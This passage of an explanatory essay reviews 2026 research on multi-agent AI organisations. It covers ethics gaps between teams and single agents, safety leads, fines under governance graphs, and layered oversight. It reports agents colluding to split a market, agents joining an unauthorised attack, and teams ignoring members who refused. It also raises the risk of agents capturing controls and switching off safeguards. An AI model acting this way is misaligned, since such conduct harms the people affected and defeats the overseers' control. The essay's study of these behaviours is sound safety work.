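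| Job | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News recommender | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis program | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

With Opus 4.1, the organisations did much better on business and much worse on ethics than single agents. Part of the consultancy ethics gap came from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal earned a top ethics score. But 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored the single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts.

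The exact structure of the organisation mattered less. Shen and colleagues built 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different patterns of email contacts, and the scores changed little with the number of connections. In the software jobs, single agents running Opus 4.1 scored about 95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight all scored roughly 75 to 85. Most of the drop seems to come from splitting the job between agents, rather than from the size of the team.

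The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. On the news recommender, its single agents and teams became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap because its single agents also scored low on ethics. With GPT-5 Mini, the organisations were often worse for business because agents failed to send emails or got the format wrong. In an earlier version, the paper's title claimed that AI organisations "are" less aligned than individual agents. The current title has "can be", which fits these results better.

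### Bad instructions or missing context

The roles in the prompts can't fully explain the gaps in the table, even if they pushed agents to put results first, because the single agents also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them. When Shen and colleagues told some of a consultancy's agents to ignore ethics, its proposals became less ethical and more profitable, but those gaps appeared with neutral prompts.

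A second possibility is that each agent had too little context to notice the harm. In one run of the news job, an agent wrote documentation stating that the goal was to minimise misinformation, while another agent's code ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. This looks like a programming mistake that nobody caught, and it could have happened without any agent intending it. A single agent writing both the documentation and the code would have been more likely to notice the contradiction.

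Sometimes the context was available, but the other agents ignored it. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns or refused to take part stopped receiving emails from colleagues that were carrying on with the job. A team that works this way can do the job even if some members refuse. If each of eight agents independently had a 50% chance of refusing, at least one would carry on 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a single agent. The real figure for the team would be lower, because copies of one model would tend to refuse the same jobs.

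### Everyone's job and nobody's

A third reason human groups often fail is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member assumes someone else will deal with a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models. A project manager divided each software job among eight coders, who had no direct contact with one another. Each version of the experiment ran about 30 times.

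In the sepsis job, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for at most 14 patients, so any program that met it would miss at least half of the cases. Treating everyone would catch every case but cost four times the budget. A team that missed more cases than the same model did alone was therefore balancing the two requirements differently, not disobeying its instructions.

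With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 with the other two. But on the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability, or even from how a team of the same model did on another job.

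Srinivasan and colleagues then had a model read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The second column of the table shows, in percentage points, how many more cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team. The third shows how much of that advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for those three steps.

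| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team | Advantage after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

Adjusting for these three behaviours removes most of the single agent's advantage, as we would expect if divided responsibility caused the gap. This does not prove that it did, because the model that labelled the logs was given the number of cases each program missed. The model had to quote evidence for every label, but that number could still have influenced what it looked for.

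The safety lead is better evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues added it deliberately and measured the change. They made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to edit anyone's files. This often brought the team back to the single agent's level, though not with every model. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably work, nor did peer reviews, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

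Giving all the coders the missing context in a written specification helped only modestly by itself. They didn't test more or notice more harm, so the specification probably helped by making them more cautious within their own parts of the program. Combining a lead with a specification worked most reliably. On the news recommender, this combination brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent, but the three behaviours explained much less of the gap on that task.

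This follow-up strengthens the original finding but is not an independent replication, because four of its authors also worked on the first paper and every model came from Anthropic. Some support comes from elsewhere. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that models that are safe alone can become unsafe when one delegates to another, and *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which the same agents speak can greatly change the outcome.

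### Fines for agents

A safety lead works inside one team, under one operator. Networks that span many owners would need rules that no single team controls. The question is already practical, because in July 2026 hundreds of agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack that nobody had authorised, according to the evaluation group METR.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose to govern agents much as regulators govern companies. A public "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the behaviour that moves it from one to another, including ways back to good standing. Software monitors what the agents do and applies the penalties. If breaking a rule gains an agent Δ and the penalty is *S*, then obeying pays whenever

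*S* > Δ

This assumes that the monitor always catches the offence. If it does so with probability *p*, the condition becomes *p* × *S* > Δ.

The research group tested the idea in a second paper, also called *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). They put two AI-run firms in a simulated market with two products, where each firm made one product more cheaply than the other. In an earlier experiment, such firms had learned to divide the market between them without exchanging messages.

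The prices and costs from that earlier experiment show why. A unit costs a firm 40 or 50 to make, and the price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units of that product on sale. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each firm's profit is 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. The lowest fine was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 here, which is more than the 356 each firm gains by dividing the market. At that rate, the monitor would have to catch them in more than 56% of rounds for the fines to outweigh the gain. Higher fines for repeat offences would lower that figure.

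Three inexpensive models played the firms, in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each condition. On a collusion scale from 0 to 4, the firms averaged 3.1 without rules, 3.0 with a written ban in their prompts, and 1.8 under the governance graph. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% without rules to 5.6% under the graph.

The written ban's failure is evidence that instructions alone may not restrain agents when breaking them is profitable. The graph's success is harder to interpret. The monitor penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the same measures determined the collusion score. The firms did change the behaviour they were fined for, but the score doesn't show whether customers paid less. The governed firms also received a notice about their standing every round, which may have helped independently of the fines.

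Pierucci and colleagues argue that rules of this kind become more attractive as networks grow. Checking how every pair of agents behaves together soon becomes impractical, while an operator has to check a set of rules only once and then monitor each agent. But an agent's gain from an offence depends on what it values, and a fine on profits won't deter an agent that doesn't care about profits, so their claim that the rules work whatever the agents want is too strong. Someone also has to foresee the harm in order to write a rule against it. The sepsis teams broke no rule that such a monitor could have enforced, since nobody could have met both targets.

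### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a future network of agents that together amount to a general intelligence. The market in which agents trade would be separate from the open internet and would stop automatically if activity surged. Before entering, each agent would have to pass safety tests, and it would have to be easy to shut down both the agent and any work it had passed to others. People and software would watch for collusion or sudden jumps in ability, using thresholds hidden from the agents so that agents couldn't stay just below them. Outside the market, law and insurance would make owners pay for harm.

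The layers would work best together if they failed independently. But AI systems would do some of the work in several layers, and if those systems ran on the same model, they could share its blind spots.

Many of these measures come from finance, where exchanges already halt trading during a crash, but Tomašev and colleagues accept that many still need to be developed for agents. They present arguments and precedents but no experiment. There is far better evidence for using a safety lead in a small team, but nobody has tested whether one could oversee thousands of agents.

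### The danger of a single mind

These experiments could be taken as an argument for giving every job to one agent. The argument against this is that a single agent has nobody to correct it. If it misjudges a treatment, or someone tampers with it, every decision it makes could be wrong in the same way. Whoever controls it would also control all the work. Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern, because outsiders can inspect and restrict exchanges between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model.

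The results on peer review weaken this argument but don't refute it. The reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, and each examined one piece of a program at a time. The safety lead also ran on that model, but it could see the whole program and change it, and it often succeeded. A network can contain effective checks if someone gives an agent the duty and the means to carry them out.

That remedy makes the team a little more like a single agent, since one member can overrule the rest. A mistaken or compromised lead could spread harm through the whole program. For a small software team, the benefit seems worth the risk. For a network that serves an entire economy, Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI agents themselves, could capture the central controls and switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. They recommend several independent overseers and limits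 on how much computing power any group of agents can acquire, but they don't claim to have resolved the tension.

### Harm with several owners

When agents with different owners contribute to one harm, each owner can blame the others, whereas a network run by one company has an obvious party to hold responsible. Tomašev and colleagues want groups of agents to be treated more like companies, which the law often holds liable as single entities so that a victim doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault. But unlike a company, agents brought together briefly for one job may have no shared assets and nobody in charge.

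They therefore propose giving every agent a permanent digital identity tied to a verified legal owner, who would also be responsible for any agents it created. Secure logs would let investigators trace a harmful result through the decisions that led to it. In medicine, those logs could contain facts that patients had asked their agents to keep private, so the clinic would have to restrict access to the logs.

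Even a perfect log might not settle who was to blame. Suppose agents A, B and C belong to different companies, the clinic counts their votes on each of the two conditions, and the treatment damages the patient's kidneys. A and B were both wrong about her kidneys, and if either had been right, she would not have been treated. But B's owner can truthfully say that its agent opposed the treatment.

The clinic chose to count the votes that way, and the patient trusted the clinic, not the three companies. It would be reasonable for the clinic to compensate her first and then recover part of the cost from the owners of A and B, under contracts signed in advance. An open network may have no organisation in the clinic's role. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents there should carry insurance, and that their owners should deposit money before the agents take on risky work. If the owners were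 bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, the insurance and deposits might be the only money the patient could claim.
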